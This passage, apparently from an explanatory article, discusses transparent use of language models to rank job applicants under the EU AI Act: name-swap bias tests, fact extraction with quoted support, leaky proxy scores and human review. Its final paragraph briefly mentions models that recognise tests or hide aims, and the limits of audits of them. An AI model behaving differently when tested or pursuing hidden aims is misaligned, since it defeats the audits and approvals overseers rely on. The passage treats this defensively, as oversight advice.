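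The company could then offer a weaker guarantee. For example, it might rerun the model with a different name on the application and see whether the ranking changes. This can reveal discrimination, but not every reason for the ranking.

A better option is to have the language model extract a few facts from each application, such as years of experience and professional certificates, and quote the passage that supports each one. A short points system would then rank the applicants. Applicants could see the facts and correct them. This matters because even if the model gets each of eight facts right 99% of the time, about 8% of applications will contain a mistake.

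A person must be able to check the extracted facts. If the language model also returns a score for "communication skills", that score could carry information about age or nationality, much as a leaky concept does. The points system would then look transparent even though the language model made the real decision.

Dividing the task doesn't take the company outside the AI Act. According to Kowalski, the Commission's draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs influence an individual decision. Involving a person doesn't change the classification either. The final guidelines were due by the end of 2026.

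Some tasks can't be reduced to checkable facts, such as judging a candidate's character from an essay. The company should then leave the decision to a person and not show them the model's ranking first, because clinicians readily followed the biased model.

An auditor who wants to know whether a model recognises tests or has hidden aims needs access to its internal activity. A company that must do such checks itself therefore needs a model whose weights it can download, even if that model is less capable. Otherwise it must rely on audits by the developer or by outside evaluators to whom the developer gives access. These checks are not yet reliable enough to rule out a hidden problem, so the company should also require approval for actions such as sending money or deleting records.
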